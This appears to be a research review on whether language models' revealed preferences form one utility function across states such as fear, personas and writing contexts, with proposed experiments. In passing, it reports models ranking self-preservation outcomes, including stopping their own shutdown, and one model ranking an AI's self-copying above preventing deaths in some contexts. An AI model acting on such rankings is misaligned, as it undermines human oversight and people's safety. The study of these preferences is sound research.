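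The isolated ratings also work poorly as utilities. If Kimi valued money as those ratings imply, it would swap a 50% chance of £10 for a sure 31 pence. But it actually chose the gamble at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher average payoff.

Marks and Vollberg then built a choice model that valued each option by the language model's own feeling ratings, and compared its fit with that of ordinary utility functions over money. In the fairest test, the language model could see its earlier ratings while choosing. For Kimi, the ratings predicted choices better than a single utility function fitted to all 30 runs, but not better than functions fitted to each run separately. Differences between runs in how Kimi valued money could therefore explain the advantage. In a second experiment, about stock trading, the ratings' advantage over the single function was no longer significant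 for Kimi. For GPT-5 nano, the ratings did not predict choices better than even the single function. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

A steered model's report of strong fear, or of none, is not a dependable check on whether the steering induced fear. A second choice task would be a better check. If a fear vector makes a model buy more insurance on one set of questions, it should also make the model keep larger reserves or pick safer routes on a second set that shares no wording with the first.

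An experiment could also compare instruction and state directly, by giving one model the same budgets in five conditions:

1. an instruction to pretend to be afraid;
2. an instruction to predict what a frightened person would buy;
3. a frightening passage with no instruction;
4. the same passage, followed by a request to choose as it normally would;
5. a fear vector, with a neutral prompt.

If the purchases in the first two conditions match, the pretending model is probably applying its theory of how frightened people choose. The fourth condition tests how easily an instruction to choose normally cancels the effect. Such an instruction does not usually remove a person's fear, so an effect that vanished on request would look more like role-play than an induced state. Choices in all five conditions might satisfy GARP, so the experimenter has to compare what the model buys as well as how consistently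 it buys.

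## Whether choices from different states fit one utility function

No published study seems to have put a language model into several states and run GARP on the choices from each state, then on the pooled choices. A few studies came close. Chen and colleagues and Wang, Yao and colleagues gave the same budgets to different personas but scored each persona separately, and Wen reported a separate score for each expert role. Tak and colleagues found that fear shifted a model's risk curve, but this does not show whether one utility function could fit both the calm and the fearful choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes whether preferences persist across economic environments as the natural next question.

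The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the model's task, its system prompt or the user's mood. Another experiment pooled choices made at different prices, but from different models rather than different states of one model.

### How far a writing task moves a ranking

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences depend on its deployment context, meaning the task it is doing when it chooses. In four of the five contexts, the task was to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, and the prompt named the task both before and after the question. The fifth context was neutral and contained only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose.

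The researchers took 50 outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues, who had found that fitted preferences survived translation, rephrasing and unrelated text in the prompt. The outcomes fell into six groups:

- money gained or owed;
- deaths prevented, or years of healthy life added, in seven world regions;
- 100 animals saved, for each of nine species;
- AI agency, such as an AI system gaining control of 100,000 high-end GPUs;
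- self-preservation, such as stopping an attempt to shut the model down;
- world events, such as a nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

Five models compared every outcome with every other one. They did so 20 times in each context, with the order reversed half the time, which made 122,500 choices per model. For each context, Trhlik and colleagues then gave every outcome a utility μ and a noise level σ. In this kind of model, the chance of choosing A over B is

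Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fixed the utility of "no change" at 0 in every context so that they could compare the others.

The models ranked outcomes in broadly similar orders across contexts. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, and an outcome typically moved 2.5 places out of 50. No writing task made the models favor nuclear war. But on average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, with a range from 44% for Llama 3.1 8B to 70% for Qwen3 30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

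| Group | Average move in rank | Comparisons with a significant move | Average rank correlation within the group | Same, for each model's worst pair of contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Self-preservation | 2.7 | 22% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| AI agency | 2.7 | 19% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

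Trhlik and colleagues write that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation. Their figures support this only weakly for self-preservation. That group has four outcomes, and three of the five models each kept the same ranking in every context. Claude's lowest correlation, 0.80, corresponds to one swap of two adjacent outcomes, and only Mistral Small 4 changed its ranking more.

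The ranking of self-preservation against everything else did change. Llama 3.3 70B always ranked the four outcomes in the same order relative to each other, but they moved an average of 2.5 places in its full ranking. A state-dependent utility function with a changing weight on self-preservation would produce this pattern.

The AI agency group includes an outcome in which someone prevents an AI system from copying and modifying itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked this outcome above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

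Trade-offs changed more across contexts than rankings did. The researchers calculated an exchange rate between two outcomes, the ratio of their utilities, in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest rate by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, this factor ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude, and the five models' medians averaged 2.47. The rate between money and human life changed by a factor of about 1.9. Some pairs had factors above 30, but a ratio becomes very large when the utility it divides by is close to zero, so the medians are a better guide.

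The main results don't include how often each model contradicted itself within a context. The fitting method treats contradictions as noise, so it gives every context a single ranking even if the choices contain cycles. The experiment is therefore informative about differences between contexts but provides little evidence about coherence within each one, and the state-dependent view requires evidence of both.

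### Whether the movement exceeds noise

The significance tests for ranks rule out ordinary sampling noise, because the researchers resampled the votes within each context to see how much the ranks varied. But the factor of 2.47 between the largest and smallest exchange rates needs a baseline, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the context has no effect. Splitting one context's votes into five batches and repeating the calculation would provide one.

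Trhlik and colleagues checked the effects of rephrasing and temperature only in a companion experiment, and only on Llama 3.3 70B. In that experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better vibes, which has a more interesting culture and which has a higher life expectancy. The share of comparisons with a significant difference was:

- 22 of 60 (37%) when the context changed;
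- 3 of 30 (10%) when the wording changed;
- 8 of 150 (5%) when the temperature changed, which is what chance would produce.

The context effect on this task is therefore clearly larger than same-state variation, at least for one model, and it appeared again under the new wording. But the rewording changed little more than a few verbs, so that the model was now "producing" a news article. A stricter baseline would compare two news articles on different subjects, just as an experiment on fear would compare two different calm scenes.

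The context significantly shifted the models' answers about life expectancy in 16 of 50 comparisons, even though that question has a correct answer. Those shifts are not changes in preference, so some of the shifts on the other questions may not be either.

The text a model writes before choosing also matters. When Qwen3 had to answer the 50-outcome questions without reasoning, its median exchange-rate factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36. But on the country questions, Llama 3.3 70B showed more significant differences without reasoning (41 of 60) than with it, so reasoning cannot be the only source of the context effect.

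Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects. This is a serious problem for some of their contexts. A vlog script is written in the presenter's voice, so the model may have chosen what the presenter would. When writing for Reddit, Claude ranked debts higher and became more favourable towards a housing crash, which may reflect how it thinks people post there.

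On balance, the results count against the strict form of the stable-preference view, in which a single utility function determines every trade-off. They favour a utility function that varies with context, but a sceptic can fairly object that nobody has run the rephrasing check on the utilities themselves.

The neutral condition was the second most divergent context, after Reddit, and the models' reasoning in it resembled a formal essay, so it does not work as a state-free baseline. An experiment on induced fear should treat the neutral prompt as one more state.

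### What a shift of this size would do to a pooled score

The choices between outcomes have no prices, so we cannot compute a CCEI for them, and a reversal between two contexts could still satisfy GARP if we count it as indifference. Comparing choice frequencies is a stricter test. For instance, if a model picked A over B in 18 of 20 essay trials but only 3 of 20 vlog trials, indifference could not explain the difference.

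Trhlik and colleagues have released all their data, so anyone could run this test. An analyst could fit one set of utilities to all five contexts and a separate set to each, then compare how well the two versions predict votes left out of the fit. If the context matters, the separate sets should predict better, and the gain should disappear when the analyst shuffles the context labels within each pair of outcomes.

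A budget experiment would have trouble detecting a change this small. Suppose the ratio of a model's weights on two goods changes by a factor of 2.47, the average of the medians above. If the model spends its money in proportion to those weights, the share it spends on the first good could rise from 39% in one state to 61% in the other. That is close to the shift from 40% to 60% that went undetected at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1). Even with ideal prices, no pair of budgets could bring the CCEI below about 0.975, so interpreting the drop would require the same-state baselines. In the calm-and-fear example, the same ratio changes by a factor of 16, so the CCEI falls to 0.8.

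### Treating states like different models

Seror, whose permutation test on households could serve for batches of model choices, has already pooled choices from language models. In October 2024, Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, had 39 models rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements said that it is morally acceptable to:

1. withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings;
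2. let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient;
3. use personal data without consent for a large social benefit;
4. risk harm to a few people to save many;
5. restrict individual autonomy for the welfare of society.

Each model answered freely once and then went through 160 rounds with a constraint. In one such round, the five ratings had to satisfy

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12.

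The first statement then counted double, so one more point of agreement with it meant two fewer points elsewhere, just as buying more of an expensive good leaves less money for others. Other rounds counted a different statement double. Seror also varied whether each rating counted up from 0 or down from 5, so some rounds traded agreement with one statement against disagreement with another. With 32 ways to set these directions and five sets of weights, there were 160 rounds. Because models make arithmetic mistakes, Seror had them choose in each round from 100 randomly drawn answers that met the constraint.

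A model's ideal rating in a moral survey might be 3 rather than the highest rating. Seror took the answer the model gave without constraints as its ideal. If a constraint would have left that answer available, he reversed all five directions.

The CCEI scores were low, with a high of 0.417 for an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Seror treats the scores as lower bounds because the 100 options might not include the answer a consistent model would have chosen. He therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated models that picked at random from the same options. Seven models scored higher than 95% of their simulated models, while about two would have done so by chance.

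That is weaker evidence of moral preferences than it seems. Five models scored below 95% of their simulated counterparts, which is also more models than chance would produce. Real models apparently depart from random choice in ways that can either raise or lower the score. One Mistral model wrote in an answer that its selection was random because it had no personal preferences. These results support the sceptic's position most, although they come from models that are now two years old.

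Seror then tested whether the seven models could share a utility function. He drew 20 rounds from each model and grouped the models much as he had grouped households. This time, each group was the largest set of remaining models whose choices together satisfied GARP at an efficiency level of 0.333, the lowest CCEI among the seven. Over 500 runs, the similarity between two models ranged from 24% to 48% and averaged about 35%. Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5 110B were the most alike.

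Seror interprets this overlap as a shared core of moral reasoning. But the paper doesn't report how often two batches from the same model would be grouped together, so readers can't tell whether 48% is close to the maximum. Two batches from Claude would not conflict with each other at a level of 0.333, because all of Claude's choices pass at 0.4, but the sorting could still separate them if only one conflicted with some third model. The paper also gives no figure for random choosers.

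To use the design on states, an experimenter would treat each state the way Seror treats a model:

1. Run the 160 rounds at least twice in each state, with the same 100 options every time.
2. Check that the choices in each state score above random ones.
3. Draw 20 rounds from each batch and sort the batches into groups, using the lowest within-state CCEI as the efficiency level.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and compare how often two calm batches land together with how often a calm and a fearful batch do.

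If fear changes the ideal ratings a model gives in its free answer, Seror's rule could give the calm and fearful models different constraints. The experimenter should fix the constraints in advance and keep only the rounds whose constraints rule out every state's ideal ratings.

### Choices that are ready to pool

Researchers could already pool the data from one benchmark of workplace decisions. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a revealed-preference software package, describes how GPT-4o mini handled 50 cases, such as support tickets, job applications and purchase requests. Each case had five possible actions. The model chose from 15 menus per case, made up of all ten pairs of actions and five sets of three.

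It did this under five system prompts: a bare instruction, a set of if-then rules, one that favoured escalating cases to people, one that favoured automation, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The benchmark uses the strong axiom, which here requires one strict ranking of the five actions. At temperature zero, the model passed in an average of 84% of case-prompt combinations. A random chooser would pass about once in 2,000 tries. The averages for the five prompts ranged from 80% to 88%, but there were only ten cases per type of work for each prompt, so these differences mean little.

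Noise does not seem to explain the failures, since only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers when the developers sampled each menu 20 times at a higher temperature. In one job application, the model preferred a phone interview to putting the candidate on hold, but chose to hold when automatic rejection was also an option. No single ranking allows both choices, so even a utility function specific to that prompt cannot explain them. Some of the other failures are refusals. In severe moderation cases where the menu listed only mild actions, the model sometimes named a harsher action that was not listed.

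PrefGraph reports pass rates for each prompt but no test across prompts, so its results do not yet show whether pooled choices fit one utility function. The data allow such a test, because the package includes every response and the menus were the same under all five prompts. If the choices under a prompt pass, they reveal a complete ranking of the five actions. Pooled choices from two such prompts would then satisfy the strong axiom only if the two rankings were identical. It would be more useful to count how many of the ten pairs of actions switch order between the two prompts, and compare that with the number that switch between repeated runs of one prompt.

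A reversal between the prompt that favours escalation and the one that favours automation would only show that the model follows instructions. Comparing the bare instruction with the request for step-by-step reasoning is better, because neither prompt favours either action.

### When the emotion is the user's

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, varied the user's emotion in conversations with six commercial models. They measured how strongly the model endorsed the user's decision, not what the model would choose for itself. The user wanted to make a risky move based on little evidence, such as leaving an office job to write full time with 500 followers and about $75 a month from essays.

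The user gave the same facts in one message, over several neutral messages, or over several messages that also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how much they encouraged the plan. The average score was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the neutral messages and 31.5 for the emotional ones. Spreading the facts over several messages made no significant difference, but adding emotion did. Splitting up the facts therefore does not explain the whole shift, although the study did not test different wordings of the neutral conversation.

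Five of the six models became more encouraging. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most, from 25.0 to 47.6. Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly less encouraging, from 10.1 to 6.9, but that change is within chance. Averaging across models would hide this difference between them, just as averaging across people would hide differences in how hunger affects them.

The shift gives little support to any of the four views. A model with one fixed concern for the user's welfare might reasonably give more support to someone who says they can breathe only when they write, because burnout is a reason to leave a job. The sceptic can attribute the same shift to emotional vocabulary. A version with prices would be more informative. The model could divide the user's savings between living costs and the new venture at several exchange rates, and the experimenter could pool its choices for a calm user with those for a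 distressed one.

### A shared signal under different personas

Another way to compare states is to examine a model's activations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from these activations which of two tasks the model will choose. The researchers trained the probe on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B in their default assistant role. It also predicted the preferences of other personas, and adding the probe's direction to the activations changed which tasks every persona chose.

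The direction may represent something like "what the current persona favours"; it does not seem to represent a fixed list of favourites. Steering along it made the model more evil under an evil persona but had no measurable effect of that kind under the default assistant. A state-dependent utility function would fit this better than a single stable one, since two personas could use the same signal and still rank the same tasks in opposite orders. However, the transfer between personas was only partial, and choices pooled across them could still contradict one another.

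## Whether the pattern can tell drives from a state-dependent utility function

Separate drives and a state-dependent utility function both predict choices that agree within each state and conflict between states. Testing more budgets of the same kind therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart.

### Why consistency scores cannot decide

If the calm choices and the fearful choices each satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem gives a utility function for each set, and together the two functions form a u(x, s) that explains every choice. A GARP violation in the pooled choices, however severe, therefore rules out a utility function u(x) that depends only on the bundle, but not u(x, s).

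A supporter of separate drives can call each of the same two functions a drive. In the running example, one function whose weight on the first good is 0.2 in calm and 0.8 in fear yields all four purchases. Two drives, one that spends a fifth of the money on the first good and one that spends four fifths, yield the same purchases. The two accounts also make the same prediction for every untried budget.

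Kalai and colleagues describe this equivalence starting from choices that take several orderings to explain. Each ordering applies to its own group of menus, and the group works like a state. Adding the state to the description of the options makes the choices rational again. Knowing how the motives combine would not help much either. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) finds that even a complete theory of how several selves reach a joint decision typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited.

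Supporters of a single state-dependent utility function, u(x, s), think that a bundle received in calm has a definite value relative to one received in fear, and supporters of separate drives think it doesn't. The purchases contain no information about this relative value, because each one compares bundles that the model would receive in the same state. We could multiply the fearful part of u(x, s) by 100 and leave the calm part alone without changing any purchase. To test whether the relative value exists, the experimenter has to let the model choose in one state what it will receive in another.

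### Choosing in calm for a fearful session

Suppose the calm model has 10 to spend at prices (2, 1) on a bundle that it will receive when afraid.

| Chooser | Weight on the first good | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| One function u(x, s), with accurate foresight | 0.8 | (4, 2) |
| One function u(x, s), with half projection bias | 0.5 | (2.5, 5) |
| A calm drive that applies its own ranking | 0.2 | (1, 8) |

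The middle row uses the formula for projection bias from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In one experiment they describe, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group guessed that the other's price was closer to its own than it really was. The owners guessed that the others would pay $3.93, and the others guessed that the owners would ask $4.39.

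A person with projection bias still has one utility function u(x, s), and their true preferences are consistent over time. Their plans fail because they mispredict their future tastes without realizing it. The test has trouble telling this bias from drives because, at full strength (α = 1 in the formula), the biased agent buys (1, 8), as the calm drive does.

Loewenstein and colleagues also concede that their simple formula is too rigid, because it uses the same α for predictions in both directions between two states. People might predict hunger well when they are full but be unable to imagine being full when they are hungry. An experimenter should therefore estimate one α for plans made in the calm state about the fearful state, and another for the reverse.

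Their analysis of durable goods suggests another way to measure α. Suppose a tool will be available in ten later sessions, five calm and five fearful, and is worth 2 per session in calm and 8 in fear. It is worth 50 in total, and a model with accurate foresight should offer up to 50 for it in either state. With projection bias, the perceived value is

10 × (5 + α × (value in the current state − 5)).

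At α = 0.5, the model would offer 35 when calm and 65 when afraid. At α = 1, it would offer 20 and 80, as would two drives that each judged the tool by their own standards. Dividing the gap between the two offers by 60 gives α.

All these predictions for drives assume that the calm drive ranks the possible outcomes of a fearful session. If it doesn't, its advance choices should be erratic and vary with small changes in wording.

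### What office workers chose when hungry

The best-known data on advance choice come from *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), in which office workers in Amsterdam chose a snack a week ahead and could change their choice on the day. The options were fruit (apples or bananas) and unhealthy snacks (chocolate bars, crisps or coated nuts). Workers made each choice either right after lunch, when most were full, or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry.

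Each of the four groups had 50 people. The last column follows from the number in each group who switched.

| When planning | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Chose one on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 54% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

(Loewenstein and colleagues print 42% and 56% for the two mixed groups' advance choices, a difference of one person in each.)

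Being hungry while planning raised the share of unhealthy advance choices by about 21 percentage points, and expecting to be hungry at delivery raised it by about 31. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. These results don't fit perfect foresight, under which hunger while planning would have made no difference, or simply following current appetite, under which the time of delivery would have made no difference.

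According to the projection-bias account, people who were in the same state both times show each state's true preferences, and the mixed groups' choices fall between theirs, as the formula predicts. But an experimenter would also see partial foresight if some people planned for their future selves and others overruled them, and averages over 50 people can't distinguish these two explanations.

The last column is hard to explain by hunger alone. People who were full both times went from 26% to 70%. Their hunger had not changed, so a function u(x, s) with s as hunger predicts the same choice both times, and so does a switch between a hungry drive and a full one. The delay seems to have mattered more than hunger. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is, but they demand self-control only from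 their future selves.

Studies of lunch orders support the same conclusion. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating* found that orders placed further ahead contained fewer calories, while the time of day, a rough guide to hunger, was unrelated to calories. Advance orders had about 100 fewer calories, or around 10% fewer, than orders for immediate consumption.

An experimenter testing a language model should hold the delay constant by having a calm model plan for a calm session and a fearful session that are equally far away. Otherwise, an effect of waiting could be mistaken for an effect of fear.

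### Why a broken plan proves little

People's tastes can also change for reasons that nobody recorded. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a perfectly consistent person could produce reversals like those in the snack experiment. Suppose that on the day of delivery there is a 20% chance that the person feels bloated and values fruit 5 units more than chocolate. Otherwise they value chocolate 1 unit more than fruit. When planning, the expected advantage of chocolate is

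0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2,

so it makes sense to order fruit. On the day, 80% of such people will want chocolate and switch to it.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under standard assumptions about the shape of preferences, the data can rule out a consistent planner only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options. In the snack experiment, at most 82% of those who had planned on fruit switched in any group, so a consistent planner remains possible. Estimates of impatience also depend heavily on unobserved changes. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, people plan to do half of a task in the first of two periods but do only 45% of it then. The estimated weight on the future relative to the present ranges from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes about the task's difficulty and when people learn about it.

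This is easier to deal with in a language model, because the experimenter can tell the calm model exactly which state it will be in and can repeat the fearful session hundreds of times. If the model nearly always picks (4, 2) in those sessions but chose (1, 8) for them in advance, a rare strong preference for (1, 8) is a much less plausible explanation. Sampling noise may still keep the reversal rate below 100%.

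Prices offer a more practical solution. In the 2026 journal version, Strack and Taubinsky show that inconsistency becomes identifiable when the chooser can "price out" the options. The working paper gives money in the distant future as an example of a yardstick, because its expected value does not change between planning and choosing. In the snack example, the planner should pay 0.2 in advance to get fruit instead of chocolate, which is the average of what they would pay on the day, counting days when they want chocolate as negative. Likewise, a frightened model's average price for a swap should match the price it set in advance while calm, provided that fear does not change the yardstick's value.

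### Binding the fearful model

Letting the calm model restrict the menu for the fearful session helps to separate misprediction from disapproval. The experimenter offers to remove either (1, 8) or (4, 2) from the later menu for a small fee:

- With accurate foresight and one function u(x, s), the model pays for neither, because it expects to pick the bundle that it also favours now.
- With complete projection bias, it expects to pick (1, 8) anyway and pays for neither.
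- A calm drive that foresees the switch pays to remove (4, 2).

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) supports the general approach. Like earlier work by Ahn and Sarver, it finds that combining preferences over menus with later choices from those menus identifies more than using either alone. But such methods usually assume that the chooser correctly predicts its own behaviour. If a model with a drive did not expect the switch, it would pay nothing, just as a biased agent would.

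*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2018) found that this assumption can fail. The researchers had 389 grocery customers in Chicago and Los Angeles each order a $10 basket from 20 foods for delivery a week later. At delivery, customers could exchange up to four items, and 46% exchanged at least one. The new baskets contained fewer fruits and vegetables. Before a later delivery, the researchers offered to remove the option to exchange, and 53% accepted. Acceptance was lower among customers who had made exchanges earlier (44%) than among those who had not (60%), which suggests that many of those who had made exchanges did not expect to change their minds.

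Accepting a restriction is therefore better evidence than refusing one. But Strack and Taubinsky show that adding data on commitment does not solve the underlying problem with broken plans, because uncertainty about future tastes also affects the decision to commit.

### Goods that carry the name of a state

Economists often treat an umbrella on a wet day and an umbrella on a dry day as two different goods. An experimenter can likewise treat the same good received in calm and in fear as two goods, which turns two goods into four. The model gets a budget of 20 for two later sessions, one calm and one fearful, and makes one spending plan for both.

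If the model has one function, looks ahead accurately and gives both sessions equal weight, it spends 10 on each. Its plans look like this:

| Planner | Prices (1, 2): for calm, for fear | Prices (2, 1): for calm, for fear |
|---|---|---|
| One function with foresight | (2, 4), (8, 1) | (1, 8), (4, 2) |
| Calm drive | (2, 4), (2, 4) | (1, 8), (1, 8) |
| Fear drive | (8, 1), (8, 1) | (4, 2), (4, 2) |

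The first row contains the four purchases from the running example. They violated GARP when treated as choices between two goods, but they satisfy it when treated as choices among four goods, because each plan would have cost 25 at the other's prices and the model had only 20. The foresighted model also makes the same plan whether it is calm or afraid when planning.

The two drives' plans are inconsistent with each other. At prices (1, 2), the calm drive's plan cost 20, while the fear drive's plan would have cost 16. At prices (2, 1), the fear drive's plan cost 20, while the calm drive's plan would have cost 16. Pooling the plans made in both states gives a CCEI of 0.8. Plans made only in calm would have passed the consistency test because they would all have come from one drive, so the experimenter must collect plans in each state.

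Partial projection bias is harder to detect. At α = 0.5, the calm model plans (2, 4) for calm and (5, 2.5) for fear at prices (1, 2). The frightened model plans (2.5, 5) for calm and (4, 2) for fear at prices (2, 1). Each plan would have cost 20.5 at the other's prices, which exceeds the total budget of 20, so the pooled plans satisfy GARP. At prices (1, 1.4) and (1.4, 1), the pooled plans violate GARP, but the CCEI is still about 0.95. Comparing the plans directly would reveal this bias more easily than a consistency score would.

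Unlike ordinary budgets, this design also lets the model trade between states. If goods in the calm session become more expensive, a model that plans ahead may move money into or out of the fearful session. The amount it moves reveals its exchange rate between the two states, which the original data could not determine. A model with no such exchange rate has no reason to divide the money the same way when asked again in the other state.

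It is important to ask the model for its plan in each state and record it, so that the experimenter does not have to infer the plan from what the model later does. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) examines the main existing attempt to detect inconsistent agents from on-path data, meaning the choices they carry out. It finds the problem very challenging and obtains a tractable test only by considering general preferences with several observations.

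### Swaps for a fee

The exchanges in the grocery experiment were free, and every item cost the same, so customers could have been indifferent between the old basket and the new one. Charging a fee for exchanges rules out that explanation, because an indifferent customer would not pay to exchange.

Suppose the model holds the bundle (4, 2), to be delivered once, at the end, in a calm session. While calm, it can swap the bundle for (2, 4) by giving up 5% of what it holds. The experimenter then induces fear and offers the reverse swap at the same rate, and keeps alternating between the two states and their offers. Because delivery happens in calm, the current state should not affect the choices of a model that has a single state-dependent utility function and looks ahead. It should give up the 5% once to get (2, 4) and refuse every later offer.

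A model with two drives would keep giving up part of its holding to swap bundles. With the weights in the running example, the model when calm would give up as much as 34% of (2, 4) to have it instead of (4, 2), and when afraid it would give up as much to reverse the swap. If each swap took 5%, the model would have about 60% of its original holding after ten swaps. The earlier money pump, in which the model bought one bundle when calm and another when afraid, did not prove incoherence, because a model that used each bundle in the state where it bought it may have received exactly what it wanted. Here the model receives only one bundle, in one known state, so it gains nothing from what it gives up.

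*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies such losses, which economists call Dutch books, among people whose tastes change. It also derives Afriat-style tests for naive choosers, who do not anticipate the change, and sophisticated choosers, who do. A sophisticated drive might refuse the first swap because it expects the other drive to undo it. One refusal is therefore weak evidence of a common objective, so the experimenter should also offer a final swap that cannot be undone.

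Projection bias can cause repeated swaps too, but only when it is strong. With these bundles and a 5% fee, a frightened model with one utility function will pay to swap back only if α is above about 0.56. A test with bundles that are closer together can detect a weaker bias if the fee is small enough.

### Which goods a state affects

Separate drives might also show up in the range of goods that a state affects. A hunger drive could change choices about food and leave the rest alone. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, compared six models of how far hunger's influence extends:

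| Model | Effect of hunger on impatience |
|---|---|
| Trait only | None |
| In-domain only | More impatient for food |
| Monetary fungibility | More impatient for food and for money, which can buy food |
| Negative spillover | More impatient for food, less for other things |
| Spillover | More impatient for food, and somewhat more for other things |
| State only | Equally more impatient for everything |

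Fifty people came in twice, once after a ten-hour fast and once after eating. They chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The rewards were chocolate bars, money and song downloads. The researchers included songs because music has no obvious way of relieving hunger.

Skrynka and Vincent measured impatience by the delay that halves a reward's value. When people were hungry, the median delay fell from 35 days to 3 for food, from about 90 to 40 for money, and from about 40 to 12 for music. On a logarithmic scale, the effect on money and music averaged about a quarter of the effect on food. The spillover model fitted far better than the other five models, with over 99% of the statistical weight.

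This result counts against a hunger drive that affects only food. It also contradicts Loewenstein's suggestion that a hungry person would choose between money now and money later as anyone else would. A sensible plan to buy food doesn't explain the result either, since choices about music shifted about as much as choices about money in standardized terms. But the rewards were hypothetical, and some of the nicotine studies that Skrynka and Vincent review found an effect on choices about cigarettes and none on choices about money.

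A state-dependent utility function can describe all six patterns, so none of them can refute it. The comparison can test a drive only if the experimenter has specified in advance which choices the drive should affect. For fear, the experimenter might compare choices about backups, money that could pay for backups, and two harmless writing topics. If the model also becomes less patient about the writing topics, a narrow safety drive cannot explain all of its behaviour.

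### Agents that give the wrong result

The tests of planning do not line up neatly with the two views:

| Chooser | Bought in calm for fear, at prices (2, 1) | Pooled plans among four goods | Repeated paid swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, accurate foresight | (4, 2) | Pass | No |
| One function, complete projection bias | (1, 8) | Fail | Yes |
| Separate drives, each following its own ranking | (1, 8) | Fail | Yes |
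| Several drives with a shared planner | (4, 2) | Pass | No |

A short-sighted agent with one utility function fails every test that an agent with two drives fails. The best way to tell them apart is to show the calm model a record of its own purchases in fear and ask it to plan again. If it had mispredicted its preferences in fear, it should move towards (4, 2). If it still chooses (1, 8), misprediction becomes a poor explanation, although a single long-term goal could also lead it to overrule those preferences.

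An agent with several drives can pass a consistency test if something coordinates them. In *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, Cosaert and Potoms model a household as three selves, one that enjoys looking forward to consumption, one that enjoys having it and one that enjoys remembering it. In the model, an internal commitment mechanism makes the household's choices consistent over time. They applied a revealed-preference test of the model to quarterly data on Spanish households and found that time inconsistency was not strictly necessary to explain the data.

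We can reasonably treat a model like this as having a state-dependent utility function. Its shared planner has to set how much of one drive's satisfaction to give up for another's, and this provides a common objective, which a model that only switched between drives would lack. Choices alone may never show whether separate mechanisms carry out the plan.

A state may also change what the model believes rather than what it wants. Suppose the first good is a backup and a frightening passage makes the model think that data loss is likely. The model would then buy more backups even if it wanted to keep its data no more than before. A calm planner who thought the fear groundless would buy fewer backups for that session, which would look like a calm drive overruling a fearful one. Offering the model bets on data loss would not show whether its beliefs or its wants had changed, because the price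 it accepts depends on both how likely it thinks a loss is and how much it would value the payout after one. The experimenter should state the risk in every prompt, check that the model can report it correctly, and repeat the test with goods unrelated to risk.

The hardest objection is that a model doesn't eat a snack or live through the following week. Unless the experimenter connects them, the call that chooses the bundle and the call that receives it share only the model's weights. The calm model might therefore choose for the frightened one as it would for a stranger, in which case buying (4, 2) could be a courtesy and buying (1, 8) could be advice. As a control, the experimenter can have the model choose for a different frightened agent with the same recorded tastes. If it makes the same choices for that agent as for its own later session, the test has measured its views about what frightened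 agents should have.

### A version for a language-model agent

An agent that repairs software can use what it buys. The first good could be snapshots, which let it undo a mistake, and the second could be searches of the documentation. The software it works in enforces the limits, so an agent that bought two searches gets only two. A notes file gives the agent some continuity from one session to the next.

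The states should come from steering, with the same task instructions throughout, so that no frightening text gives the agent new information about danger. A calm vector and a fear vector, both at moderate strength, would do. The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Let the agent buy snapshots and searches for immediate use in each state, on about 40 budgets with similar prices. Continue only if the choices within each state are consistent and the purchases differ between states by more than repeated batches from one state do.
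2. Start a planning session in one of the two states. Tell the agent that two later sessions will follow, one in each state, with tasks of equal difficulty and the same stated risk of failure. Randomize their order.
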